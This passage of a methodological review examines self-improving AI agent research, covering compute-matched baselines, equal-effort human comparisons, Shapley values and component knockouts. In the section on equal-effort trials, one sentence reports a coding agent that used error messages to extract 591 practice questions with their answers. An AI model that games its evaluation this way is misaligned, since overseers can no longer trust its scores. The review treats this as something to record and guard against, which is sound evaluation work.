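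The figures also show how easily a test on the search tasks can mislead. The evolved harness averaged 69.7% when each attempt counted separately, about 2 points above the original 67.6%. Its higher score of 79.0% suggests a gain of 11 points, but about 9 of those came from having five chances. When Wang and colleagues evolved the harness on 45 tasks, chose a version with ten others and tested it on the remaining 34, the average score was 63.2% both before and after. They blame overfitting. That may be right, but the evolved harness had gained only 2 points on its own search tasks, and a test with 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of that size.

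Wang and colleagues didn't count the computation used to write the edits as part of the budget. This omission favours the two methods that change the harness, so it can't explain why they failed to win on Terminal-Bench. The omission matters more in the second set of experiments, where changing the harness did win.

These experiments used ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games in which the agent must work out the rules. An agent that could revise its memory, skills and tools as it played scored 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 43.3 for the same agent with a fixed harness. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. In one game, GPT-5.6 kept misreading the symbols on the screen. When it could revise only its memory, it was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 moves. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and finished the game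 in 256 moves.

Several more tries are very unlikely to have produced that result, but this experiment limited the agents to 2,000 game moves rather than a fixed amount of computation. Writing and running tools didn't count as moves, and the agents ran their own tools between 130 and 200 times per game. A fairer test gave both kinds of agent 12 hours on each of five strategy and simulation games. The agents that revised their harness still did better, but by much less. They scored 54.7 against 48.3 with Opus 4.8, and 49.8 against 45.9 with GPT-5.4.

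Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *BOXBOX*, where agents had four hours to make real software projects run faster. Their agent can pause at any time to rewrite its own harness, but the pause counts towards the four hours. On 50 tasks, it made the software 1.70 times as fast, compared with 1.44 times for the same agent with a fixed harness. An agent whose harness had evolved beforehand on other projects reached only 1.28 times, even though the search for that harness didn't count towards its four hours. Self-editing can evidently be worth the computation it uses when a task is long and the agent can apply what it learns within that task.

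The size of the budget can also decide which method looks best. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares an ordinary coding agent with two methods that repeatedly revise a solution. The two methods lead early, but their lead shrinks as all three get more computation. When Wang and colleagues doubled the number of attempts for Opus 4.6, task-specific harness changes moved from just behind sequential refinement (89.9% against 90.4%) to just ahead of it (94.4% against 93.1%), though both gaps are within the noise. Comparing methods at several budgets is therefore safer than comparing them at one.

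### Matching the cost of the search

Search budgets can differ greatly between methods. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with three existing ones run at their usual settings. The existing methods allow up to 4,800, 660 and 300 practice attempts, while the new one stops at 200 attempts and model sessions combined. The method with 4,800 attempts scored below the unedited agent on two of three harnesses. Yet Huang and colleagues found that both editors they tested built better harnesses in 48 hours than in 24. Nobody can tell in advance how much a larger budget will help, so the safest course is to make the budgets equal. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) does this by comparing four variants of Hyperagents after each has used 145.8 million tokens.

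But a loop can have the same budget as another loop and still be no better than a method with no loop. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (February 2026) tested this on ShinkaEvolve in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. In ShinkaEvolve, a language model writes programs that try to solve a mathematical problem, such as packing 26 circles into a square, and the system feeds some of the better programs back to the model to improve. This is a program search rather than a self-improving agent, because neither the model nor the system around it changes.

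Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods a budget of $20 for each of nine problems. Independent sampling generates up to 2,000 programs from the same prompt and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs at a time, and the prompt includes three working programs picked at random from the previous batch, regardless of score. It starts over after ten batches.

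| Method | Better than ShinkaEvolve | Equal | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent sampling | 2 problems | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential sampling | 4 problems | 2 | 3 |

ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, so a fair reading is that it and sequential sampling did about equally well. Even a tie is a poor result for ShinkaEvolve, the more complicated method, because its rules for storing programs and choosing parents should have given it an advantage.

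Gideoni and colleagues found that what people put into the search mattered more. With a prompt full of expert hints about circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs, compared with one of three with a plain prompt. On another problem, they rewrote the mathematical formulation to allow a larger class of functions. All three methods then improved to 0.3482 from 0.3521, the best the searches had reached under the old formulation (lower is better). If one method gets a better prompt than another, its advantage can be mistaken for the effect of a better search.

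Despite these findings, a self-editing agent might do better than sampling, since its editor may improve during the run. The same control could test this for the DGM by spending $22,000 on independent edits of the seed agent, testing each one and keeping the best. If that produced an agent that solved 50% of the tasks, neither the archive nor self-editing would have been necessary.

Another experiment by Gideoni and colleagues is closer to self-improving agents, because the programs were agents. ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling each designed agents that answered competition mathematics questions with up to ten calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. On the test questions, every designed agent did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The designs had looked better during the search because each was scored on only 90 answers, so luck played a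 large part in the choice. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the best candidates from independent sampling more thoroughly before choosing, they found an agent about as good as a vote over ten answers, which requires no search.

### What an editor gains from seeing earlier designs

Independent sampling also tests whether a search builds on its own discoveries. El and colleagues tried this on ADAS and also tested a third editor, which saw the seven best designs so far. The table shows averages over three runs of 30 rounds.

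| What the editor saw | Best agent, search questions | Average of the 15 best, search questions | Best agent, test questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All earlier designs | 55.0 | 44.0 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting agents | 60.0 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 60.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 |

Showing the editor a few good designs worked better than showing it everything, but the advantage came entirely from the multilingual mathematics benchmark, where the test scores were 53.5 and 41.2. On the other three benchmarks together, the two approaches scored about the same. Showing the editor a few good designs was no better than showing it no new designs when judged by the best agent's score on the test questions, although the average of the 15 best designs was about 2 points higher.

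Here too, equal numbers of rounds didn't mean equal computation. The editor that saw all the earlier designs had to read a longer prompt each round, so each new design took more computation to produce than the last, and its agents also used the most computation when run. It still did worse, so matching the budgets would probably have widened the gap. The experiment doesn't show why the extra designs hurt. GPT-4o, the editor in these runs, may have handled the long prompt poorly, or the many mediocre designs in it may have been poor examples to follow. A newer model might handle both better.

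### When a costly search pays off

The obvious reply to these comparisons is that a search happens once, while the agent it produces can work on any number of tasks. Five attempts cost five times as much on every new task. Let $F$ be the cost of the search, $a$ the evolved agent's cost per task, and $b$ the cost per task of a seed agent with enough attempts to do equally well. The search has paid for itself after

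$$n=\frac{F}{b-a}$$

tasks, provided that $b$ is larger than $a$. If the DGM's best agent saved one dollar per task in this way, its $22,000 search would break even after 22,000 tasks.

A cheaper search can pay for itself after far fewer uses. *SkillMOO* (2026) describes a search for improved written instructions on 12 software tasks, costing $1.76 to $13.73 per task. The new instructions made the agent cheaper to run, and the savings covered the cost of the search after 5 to 682 uses, with a median of 45. That calculation leaves out any benefit from solving more tasks.

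An evolved harness may also stay useful after the model it was built for is replaced. The search and tests in *MESH-Harness* (2026) cost $166.61 in total, of which only $1.98 went to testing the finished harnesses. With three other models and no further search, the harnesses stayed 4 to 6 points ahead of those from Meta-Harness and cost slightly less to run. This shows that a harness can be reused. It doesn't show that the harness would beat a seed agent with extra attempts, because Meta-Harness is also a costly search.

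The reply depends on the gain carrying over to new tasks. Wang and colleagues' held-out test showed no gain, and in Tan and colleagues' experiment the harness evolved on other projects was worse than the one it started from. In either case, no number of future tasks would make up for the computation spent. The reply is more plausible for the DGM's agent, which also doubled the seed agent's score on a benchmark that the search hadn't used, although a fixed editor might have found an equally good harness with less computation.

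## Human-designed agents as the comparison, at equal effort

Giving a seed agent extra attempts shows what computation can do without a better design, but not whether finding a better design required a loop. Many seed agents are deliberately crude, so an engineer would also raise their scores with a few days' work. The fairest test gives that engineer the same seed agent, task model, practice tasks, feedback, time and money as the loop. If both produce equally good agents, the loop has saved human labour, which may be worth a lot, but it hasn't improved the agent more than an expert could.

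Researchers usually compare with a published agent instead, because that is easier. But its developers may have built it for another model, budget or purpose, and a harness that suits one model may not help another much. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent evolved with o3-mini solving the tasks and doubled the seed agent's score on the whole benchmark. When both agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the seed agent scored 32.0% and the evolved one 33.3%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 35.6% and 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues, who ran these tests, take the results as a sign that the improvements generalise, but each gap is only about three tasks out of 225. A human-designed agent may lose its advantage in the same way when it runs on a model it wasn't built for.

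### One prompt, rewritten by hand

The Hyperagents paper comes closest to an equal comparison, although people designed only the editor's instructions there, not a whole agent. The DGM's diagnosis prompt assumes that the task is programming. Zhang and colleagues applied the DGM to paper review and robot reward design, both with this prompt unchanged and with a version they rewrote for the new tasks (DGM-custom). They compared both versions with DGM-H, whose agents write their own instructions. All three systems started from the same task agent and made 100 edit attempts. The table gives median test scores over five runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

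| System | Who wrote the editor's instructions | Paper review | Robot reward design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGM | People, for programming | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM-custom | People, for the new tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| DGM-H | The agents, starting from one line | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The rewritten prompt is surprisingly plain. It adds the task agent's code and replaces the software issue and its hidden tests with a description of the task and a report on the results, followed by a request for one improvement to the "coding/task agent". It contains no advice on how to judge a paper or make a robot jump, unless the task description includes some.

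Those few changes turned a system with a median of zero into one that worked. The same self-editing achieved nothing in the median run when the instructions directed it to the wrong task, so it can't explain the whole gain, though anyone who saw only DGM-custom's scores might think it did. The DGM's programming results depend on the same kind of human work, which the fixed-editor control left in both runs.

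DGM-H's agents replaced this work without loss, and perhaps with some gain. Neither of its leads over DGM-custom is statistically significant, but with only five runs per system, that is weak evidence that the two are equal. Zhang and colleagues used a test that compares runs in pairs. Winning all five pairs gives a p-value of 0.03, and a single loss, however small, raises it to at least 0.06. The robots' behaviour suggests a real difference, since DGM-custom's rewards often taught the robot only to stand tall, while DGM-H's nearly always taught it to jump.

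DGM-H also had the advantage that its agents could revise their instructions throughout the run, whereas the human writers' customised prompt stayed fixed. A person who read the first 20 results and then adjusted the prompt might have closed the gap.

Agents from the DGM-custom runs gained nothing when they moved to mathematics grading, a task on which DGM-H's editors did well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DGM-custom's success relied on the customisation. That is probably right, but the transfer test seems to have reverted to the original programming prompt, which would have removed the human contribution. The customised prompt is general enough that it might have worked for grading too.

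### Agents that people had already published

Zhang and colleagues also compared DGM-H with existing human designs. For paper review, they used the reviewer from The AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes research papers. The reviewer scored 0.630, eight papers out of 100 below DGM-H's median but above DGM-H's worst run. People designed it to criticise AI-written papers so the system could improve them. Its prompt instructs the model to reject a paper when in doubt, which is reasonable for a critic but hurts its score on a test where about half the papers were accepted. The reviewer's code also contains a prompt that instructs the model to accept when in doubt. DGM-H had 100 labelled papers to learn from and another 100 for choosing between versions. A person with the same papers could at least have checked which prompt did better.

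The human baseline for robot rewards is even weaker. It is a simple height-based reward that scored 0.348, and an expert who knew that jumping scores higher would be unlikely to settle for it.

The mathematics grader is a better test because the loop started from a serious human design. ProofAutoGrader is a detailed marking prompt from the team that made the grading benchmark. After 200 attempts, a transferred editor had raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601, though the mean absolute error of its marks fell only from 0.178 to 0.175. Some of the improvement may come from tuning to the questions used in the search, since the full benchmark includes them. The loop found something that the original designers had missed, but it had 200 chances to adapt the grader to o4-mini, and an engineer with 200 tries on the same questions might have found as much.

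### OpenHands, Aider and Codex

Comparisons between coding agents look more impressive because the human-designed agents are popular tools that people have worked on for a long time. The table shows how closely three of these comparisons were matched.

| Comparison | Same model | Same tasks | Same feedback | Same effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGM and OpenHands | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No |
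| DGM and Aider | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| SelfSearch and Codex | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In April 2025, OpenHands was the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 51.0% on the 200 tasks used to test the DGM's strongest agents, and the DGM's best agent scored 50.0%. The DGM's 30-point gain therefore took a deliberately basic agent to about the level human designers had already reached.

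The DGM's discoveries were also familiar. It added tools for viewing part of a file and replacing an exact piece of text, as SelfSearch did later. Yang and colleagues note that SelfSearch's tools resemble designs that researchers had already found effective for coding agents. The DGM may still have found a few details that an expert would have missed, but its score isn't evidence that it did.

Effort is harder to compare. Zhang and colleagues point out that human engineers are expensive, but the DGM also had human designers, and nobody has counted the hours on either side. At an assumed $100 an hour, the $22,000 spent on the SWE-bench run would pay for both 110 hours of an engineer's time and 31 tests on 60 tasks each. An engineer who started from the DGM's seed agent with that budget would be a much better comparison than OpenHands, which is a general platform with a longer history.

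On Polyglot, the DGM's best agent scored well above Aider, a popular open-source coding agent. Aider's developer introduced Polyglot in December 2024, five months before the DGM paper came out, though Zhang and colleagues say that people had tested and developed Aider against it for over a year. The benchmark's usual rules let an agent see the results of failed tests once and try again. Zhang and colleagues allowed both agents a single attempt, which they consider more realistic, but only the DGM had evolved under that rule.

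SelfSearch tied with OpenAI's Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The open-source project Apache Maka had tested nine harnesses on the benchmark's 89 tasks, all with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, and Codex came first with 73 tasks solved (82.0%). Yang and colleagues ran one of their evolved agents with the same model and similar settings, and it also solved 73. Each agent solved seven tasks that the other failed. With results that differ on 14 tasks, chance could easily hide a true difference of several tasks in either direction.

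The tie is a good result for a search that cost $4.03, but that figure excludes the human work on the editor's instructions. The DeepSeek search, which produced this agent, received a page of design guidance that the GPT search did not. The page included advice that an experienced engineer might give a junior colleague, such as to check the exact form in which the model would call a new tool, and to avoid extra planning and review steps unless they had proved useful.

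Codex ran on a model from another company. Yang and colleagues give only the evolved agent's score, 82.0%, under these settings, which allowed more reasoning and many more steps than their main experiments. In those experiments, the same agent scored 73.0% and the seed agent 65.2%. Without a seed-agent run under the new settings, readers can't tell how much the search contributed to the 82.0%.

### When automated design is cheaper

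Even a loop that finds nothing new could be worth running if it costs less than the alternative. In October 2025, El and colleagues worked out when this happens for ADAS-style searches, using the cost of each correct answer. Let $c_d$ be the designed agent's cost per question and $p_d$ its accuracy, and let $c_h$ and $p_h$ be the same figures for the best human design. To produce as many correct answers, the human design would need $c_h\,p_d/p_h$ dollars per question. With $F$ again as the cost of the search, the designed agent breaks even after

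$$n = \frac{F}{\dfrac{p_d}{p_h}\,c_h - c_d}$$

questions, or never if there is no saving per question. Suppose the human design answers 60% correctly at 1 cent per question and the new agent answers 66% at 1.05 cents. The saving is 0.05 cents, so a search that cost $7.50 would pay for itself after 15,000 questions.

In El and colleagues' experiments, automated design paid off on two of four datasets, reading comprehension (DROP) and general knowledge (MMLU), and only after about 15,000 questions. Both cases used the editor that was shown only the seven starting designs. The editor that was shown all its earlier designs, as in ADAS, never paid off. A large gain in accuracy did not guarantee a saving. On multilingual mathematics, the first editor's agents scored 51.8% against 38.4% for the best human design, which is 35% more correct answers, but they never broke even. The formula therefore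 implies that they cost at least 35% more per question.

This calculation treats the human designs as free, since they are general methods that anyone can copy from published papers. An engineer who designs an agent for one dataset has to be paid. If that work costs $F_h$, the numerator becomes $F - F_h$, and in the example above ten minutes at $100 an hour would make the automated search cheaper from the first question. But a tailored human design would probably be more accurate than the general ones, which would reduce the saving. The figure of 15,000 is specific to GPT-3.5 as the task model and GPT-4o as the editor, and it could be very different with newer models.

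### Agents that build agents in 12 or 24 hours

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) gives a coding agent a firm limit of 12 or 24 hours to write another agent. The coding agent gets practice tasks, a service that scores each draft, and a fixed task model. The finished agent then takes a hidden test. The coding agent itself doesn't change, so the benchmark measures its skill at writing agents, not self-improvement.

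Lu and colleagues tested 39 combinations of model and task type, with three runs of each. The average score beat the best human baseline in five combinations.

| Task type | Human baseline | Combinations that beat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 73.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (78.3%), Claude Opus 4.6 (74.4%) |
| Graduate-level science | 59.7% | None |
| Competitive programming | 55.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 (55.7%) |
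| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 63.7% | None |
| Command-line tasks | 32.6% | Claude Opus 4.7 (39.3%), DeepSeek V4 Pro (34.5%) |

Opus 4.6's two wins were both by less than one test task. The clearest win is Opus 4.7's on command-line tasks, where all three of its agents beat all three runs of the human baseline. Opus 4.6 averaged only 26.2% on those tasks, so one new model version made a large difference, and the count of five may already be out of date.

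The "human baseline" differs between rows. For software repair and command-line tasks, it is the better of two established harnesses, Terminus-2 and OpenHands. For the other three, it appears to be an untuned minimal agent with standard prompts. If so, 18 of 21 combinations failed to beat an agent that took almost no human effort, which is a worse result than losing to experts. No engineer worked on either kind of baseline for 12 or 24 hours with the same practice tasks and scoring service.

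The same problem affects the comparison of reliability. Lu and colleagues found that the standard deviation of scores was more than 10 points in a third of the combinations, but at most 5.3 points for the human baselines. However, each human baseline is one agent tested three times, while the coding agents built a new agent in every run. A fair comparison would require three engineers to each build an agent.

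The best agents used well-known techniques. Those for mathematics, science and programming contests sampled several answers in parallel and took a vote, and some ran code to check their work. The instructions for the mathematics task had suggested both voting and code. The best agents for software repair and command-line tasks were simple loops with a few tools and a reminder to check the result. An expert could have built any of these agents, though perhaps not as quickly or as cheaply.

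### What an equal-effort trial would record

A trial would need several engineers and several runs of the loop, since results vary across both. Each engineer and each run would start from the same seed agent and task model, with the same practice tasks, failure records and limits on time, spending and tests. The researchers would record every version and its score, the hours worked, the money spent on models, and any attempt to obtain the answers. (In the Meta-Agent Challenge, one coding agent used error messages to extract 591 practice questions with their answers.) They would count the hours people spent on the loop's prompts as part of the loop's effort. An independent team would then test the final agents on held-out tasks.

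The results should show the best score at each level of spending, because the winner could change with the budget. An engineer might fix the obvious faults in an afternoon and then run out of ideas, while the loop keeps finding small improvements. A second round could start from a strong human-designed agent that already has the obvious fixes.

The trial would also need a rule on how much AI help the engineers may use. Few engineers now write a harness without a coding assistant, so banning assistants would make the human side unrealistically slow. One group could work without an assistant, and another could use the loop's editor model as one. If the second group matched the loop's results, the model would have contributed much of the skill, and the loop's main benefit would be that it runs without supervision.

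None of the comparisons above included engineers given the same budget as the loop. Lu and colleagues cite a closer precedent, RE-Bench (2024), in which human experts and AI agents worked on the same AI research tasks under time limits. One task was to build a harness that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems. The agents were ordinary coding agents, but the same design would work with a self-improving loop.

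## Removing discovered components to see which ones carry the gain

In a knockout, researchers remove one discovered component from the finished agent and test the agent again to see whether that component matters. After 80 rounds, an agent may contain a dozen new tools and rules, and perhaps only two of them do anything useful. Comparing the evolved agent with its seed, or with an engineer's design, doesn't show which ones are useful.

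Researchers usually call removing a discovered component an ablation, but they also use that word for removing part of the search method that people designed, such as the archive, and running the loop again. Removing a discovered component tests the agent, while rerunning the loop tests the search and may produce entirely different components. One set of results can include both kinds of experiment. In *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026), the average score falls from 83.1 to 77.3 without the agent's memory, and to 73.4 when a generic procedure replaces the specialised one for updating what the agent has learned. The largest loss therefore comes from changing the update procedure rather than from removing anything the agent had learned.

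### When components overlap

Two simple tests measure how much a component contributes. A leave-one-out test removes it from the finished agent, and an add-one-in test adds it to the seed agent. The two tests give different results when components overlap in function.

| Agent | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Seed | 20 |
| Seed with A | 35 |
| Seed with B | 35 |
| Seed with both | 40 |

Components A and B together gain 20 points over the seed. Removing either one reduces the gain by only 5 points, because the other still provides most of it. These two losses add up to 10 points, so half of the gain seems to come from neither component. Adding either component alone to the seed gains 15 points, and these two gains add up to 30 points, 10 more than the total.

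The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over every order in which the components could arrive. A adds 15 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is 10, and so is B's. In general, for a set $N$ of $n$ components, where $v(S)$ is the score of the seed agent with the components in $S$,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

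These values always add up to the total gain, but they can hide how the components interact. If A and B were each useless alone and together raised the score from 20 to 40, each would again get 10. It's therefore best to publish the separate scores as well.

The calculation needs a score for every combination. Ten components have 1,024 combinations, which would cost about $360,000 to test at the DGM's price of $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks. *AgentSHAP* (2025) describes a cheaper method, which tests only a sample of the combinations of an agent's tools, but its $v$ measures how closely an answer resembles the full agent's answer, not whether the answer is right. *SkillShapley* (2026), which applies the idea to steps of a written procedure, notes that most estimation methods assume combinations are much cheaper to test than they are for agents.

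Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five human-designed components: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Llama-3.1-8B solved 24% of 100 arithmetic problems with all five components and 42% when planning was removed. Planning therefore lowered accuracy by 18 points in the full agent, but its Shapley value, a weighted average of its effect across combinations, was only −5.7 points. On a question-answering benchmark, some components hurt in one combination and helped in another, but a statistical model that gave each component one fixed effect still explained 92% of the variation, so removing components one at a time isn't always misleading.

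### A total that hid a gain

*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (Nguyen, Tan and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed study of which parts of an evolved harness produce its gain. The researchers used the prompt optimiser GEPA to have the small model Qwen2.5-7B write its own instructions. They divided the instructions into four sections, all initially empty: role, strategy, action format, and control (when to repeat, check or stop).

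The search was limited to 64 practice attempts. One version evolved the instructions as a single text, and another evolved the four sections in turn, with 16 attempts per section. On 134 held-out household tasks from ALFWorld, the four-section version scored 0.657, while the single text and the empty instructions both scored 0.642. The difference is two tasks, so the search appears to have failed. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved each section alone, with 32 attempts.

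| Section evolved alone | Success rate | Tasks gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | 0.672 | 4 |
| Strategy | 0.649 | 1 |
| Action format | 0.649 | 1 |
| Control | 0.761 | 16 |

The four-section total had hidden the control section's 12-point gain because of the limited budget. To accept an edit, the optimiser had to test the old and new versions on three tasks each, then the new one on about ten more, or roughly 16 attempts in all. It had only 16 attempts per section, so it accepted no edits and all four sections stayed empty.

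Nguyen and colleagues point out that the four separate gains add up to 16.4 points, against 1.5 for the full version, and call the system strongly sub-additive. Their comparisons don't test whether the evolved parts overlap, as in the example above, because none of them combined the separately evolved texts into one set of instructions. The "full" agent had exactly the same text as the seed agent.

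The map has a similar problem. After 32 attempts, only the control section had any text, so the other three rows are also reruns of an agent with empty instructions. The search found nothing worth keeping in those sections, but a good strategy section could still help. The reruns do provide a measure of noise. Across the seed run and four others with the same empty text, the agent solved between 86 and 90 tasks. With the control section, it solved 102, well above that range.

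Two further results support the control section less strongly. It gained 8.2 points in a run with 64 attempts and 5.2 points in a separate set of runs with 60 attempts per section, but neither gain is statistically significant. In that separate set, all four sections did acquire text, and the other three gained nothing in total. The control section therefore probably accounts for most of the gain, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

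Nguyen and colleagues also ran leave-one-out tests, in which they left out one section and evolved the other three again from scratch, rather than deleting the section from the finished agent as in a knockout. Leaving out the role section, which was empty anyway, lowered the score by nine tasks. Deleting an empty section can't lower the score, so the loss must come from the new search or from noise.

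On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the scores were 0.518 for the empty instructions, 0.539 for the single text and 0.545 for the four sections. All four sections again stayed empty, which made that agent identical to the seed agent, yet the p-value for the difference between them was 0.054. Giving the control section all 64 attempts produced no text either. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that WebShop has no recurring failure that a general rule could fix, but a small model may have failed to find the rule.

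### Knockouts on a finished agent

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, removed parts from agents whose evolution had ended. The agents plan trips using Qwen3.5-4B, and a much larger model, Kimi K3, wrote the edits to their harness. The human-written seed harness had a ledger that plans could cite, a checkpoint partway through, a gate before submission, and rules that blocked certain actions. Over 13 rounds, the loop added a file of lessons and three tools, and made some smaller changes. The table shows scores on 72 held-out tasks, where differences below about 0.05 are within the noise.

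| Removed from the finished agent | Source | Score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | 0.314 | – |
| Lessons file | loop | 0.194 | −0.120 |
| Three tools | loop | 0.224 | −0.090 |
| Three rewritten rules and prompts | loop | 0.287 | −0.027 |
| Automatic corrections and reminders | loop | 0.313 | −0.001 |
| Everything the loop added | loop | 0.187 | −0.127 |
| Submission gate | people | 0.237 | −0.077 |
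| Ledger | people | 0.254 | −0.060 |
| Checkpoint | people | 0.330 | +0.016 |

The gain evidently comes from the lessons and the tools. Removing the lessons lowers the score by 0.120 and removing the tools lowers it by 0.090, a total of 0.210, but removing everything the loop added lowers it by only 0.127. If the two overlapped, the separate drops would add up to less than the drop from removing both. Without the lessons file, all the other discoveries together left the agent at 0.194, hardly better than the seed's 0.187. The lessons and tools seem to depend on each other, although the pattern was much weaker on the 48 tasks used in the search.

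Removing a component can also break instructions that refer to it, as seems to have happened with a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its loop had added only a lessons file, and removing that file lowered the held-out score from 0.438 to 0.362. Removing the ledger, along with the gate and checkpoint that depend on it, lowered the score to 0.292, below the 0.346 the model scored with no harness. The lessons seem to have depended on the ledger, since 61 of 95 final plans in the runs without it cited ledger entries that didn't exist. Some of the loss therefore comes from instructions that no longer made sense, and a fairer knockout would also remove the references to the missing part.

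A component that does nothing can also look useful when judged by score alone. In one of Tian and colleagues' rounds with the 9B model, the agent scored 0.399 with a new tool and 0.379 with a new set of lessons. The agent had never called the tool, so the loop rejected it and kept the lessons. However, their loop for the 4B model accepted a change that turned on a self-check whose prompt file didn't exist. They now require evidence that new code has run at least once before judging its score.

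### Removing parts of the search

The Mendel Gödel Machine, a descendant of the DGM from August 2026, illustrates the other kind of ablation. The DGM bases each edit on one failed attempt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, added two kinds of edit based on comparisons. In one, the agent compares its own attempts at two tasks. In the other, it compares its attempt at a task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another line of descent. They removed each kind in turn and reran the search with the same budget of 200 task attempts. For a version with neither kind, they ran an earlier system, HGM, on the same budget.

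| Comparisons available to the editor | Polyglot score (60 tasks) |
| --- | --- |
| Both kinds | 93.2% |
| Only with other agents | 79.7% |
| Only between the agent's own attempts | 74.6% |
| Neither (HGM) | 77.9% |
| Seed agent, before any search | 50.8% |

Removing either kind costs 13.5 or 18.6 points, so both look essential. Yet adding just one of them to HGM changes the score by +1.8 or −3.3 points, so neither looks useful alone. The Shapley values are 10.2 points for comparisons with other agents and 5.1 for comparisons between an agent's own attempts. (HGM also chooses its practice tasks differently, so this isn't quite a clean set of four.)

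The two kinds of comparison may work best together, but one lucky run of the full system would produce the same pattern, because removing either kind would then be measured against an inflated score. With 60 tasks, each score has a standard error of around 5 points, not counting variation between searches. Liu and colleagues say that cost limited how many independent searches they could run. HGM also gained 27 of the 42 points with neither kind of comparison.

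In *ImproveAnyTask*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced each of three designed parts of a loop that trains language models with a simpler version. The losses were 7.7, 5.5 and 9.7 points. They can't be read as shares of the gain, because they add up to nearly 23 points and the full system had gained only 12.2. The parts work in sequence, so a good diagnosis of the model's errors is wasted if the training then goes wrong. Yao and colleagues note that the altered loops could choose different data and training settings, so each loss measures a part's overall effect on the run, not the contribution of a single check or data choice. Because the replaced parts belong to the training loop, the results also don't identify any tool or rule in the finished agent that matters.

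The opposite problem, overlapping gains, also occurs in searches. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), each of four ways of diagnosing failures, used alone, raised the score from 30 to between 40 and 65. Those four gains add up to 105 points, but using all four together raised the score by only 45, to 75. Adding parts one after another, as in *HarnessCompass* (2026), avoids double counting, but the credit each part receives then depends on the order. With three parts, a single sequence tests only one of six possible orders.

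*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, June 2026) describes a system that drafts legal documents and learns by editing its tools, reference data and written procedures. It compares these edits with two other ways to improve an agent, extra reasoning effort and a tool that supplies document summaries. On ten hard tasks, the edits the system kept raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 45.3% to 55.8% of the grading criteria. Extra reasoning effort was less dependable. GPT-5.5 scored higher at the high setting than at medium but dropped at the highest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher at medium than at low or high. The summary tool brought no gain on average.

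Geng and Liu conclude that improvement comes dependably from procedures the loop has checked and kept, not from extra computation or any single tool. The experiments only partly support this. The effort test used stronger models than the loop did, so the gains aren't directly comparable. The 55.8% is the best score on the same ten tasks used to choose which edits to keep, so it probably includes some luck. The summary tool was a single tool added from outside, so its failure is weak evidence about the tools already in the system, which GPT-5.5 used heavily on the full benchmark.

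Knockouts would help here, especially for the written procedures. The full system has 1,251 of them, as many as the benchmark has tasks. Geng and Liu had an audit replace task-specific content with general advice, but a simple way to test how general the procedures are would be to give the agent a procedure written for a similar task. If most of the gain disappeared, the procedures would be less general than they look.

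### Tracing a component to its origin

Even a perfect knockout shows only that the finished agent's score depends on a component, not who or what produced that component. Tian and colleagues' 4B agent scored 0.077 lower without the gate that people had written and 0.090 lower without the tools that the loop had added, and we couldn't tell from those two losses which component was human work and which was discovered. Removing a component that only gives the agent extra attempts would also lower the score.

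The result also depends on the task model. Lin and colleagues found that models differ in how well they use what an editor wrote. Qwen3.5-4B relied on its new tools, while Qwen3.5-9B never called three of the tools that Kimi K3 wrote for it. Removing an unused tool would not lower the score, however well designed the tool was.

Researchers can trace a component's origin by finding the first saved version that contains it. They can then check which model wrote that edit and what input it had, including the prompt, the diagnosis of the failure, and the code already in the seed agent. In three of SelfSearch's four lines, for instance, the most-used new tool was added in the first round, before the editor had changed.

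Tian and colleagues' records make this kind of tracing possible. Kimi K3 wrote the lessons file in round 2 and the tools in rounds 6, 8 and 13. The knockouts therefore show which parts of a stronger model's work helped Qwen, not that Qwen improved itself. The score on the search tasks rose by only 0.017 when the lessons file was added, but fell by 0.067 when it was removed from the finished agent. The difference is close to the noise, but it would be consistent with later additions making the lessons more useful.

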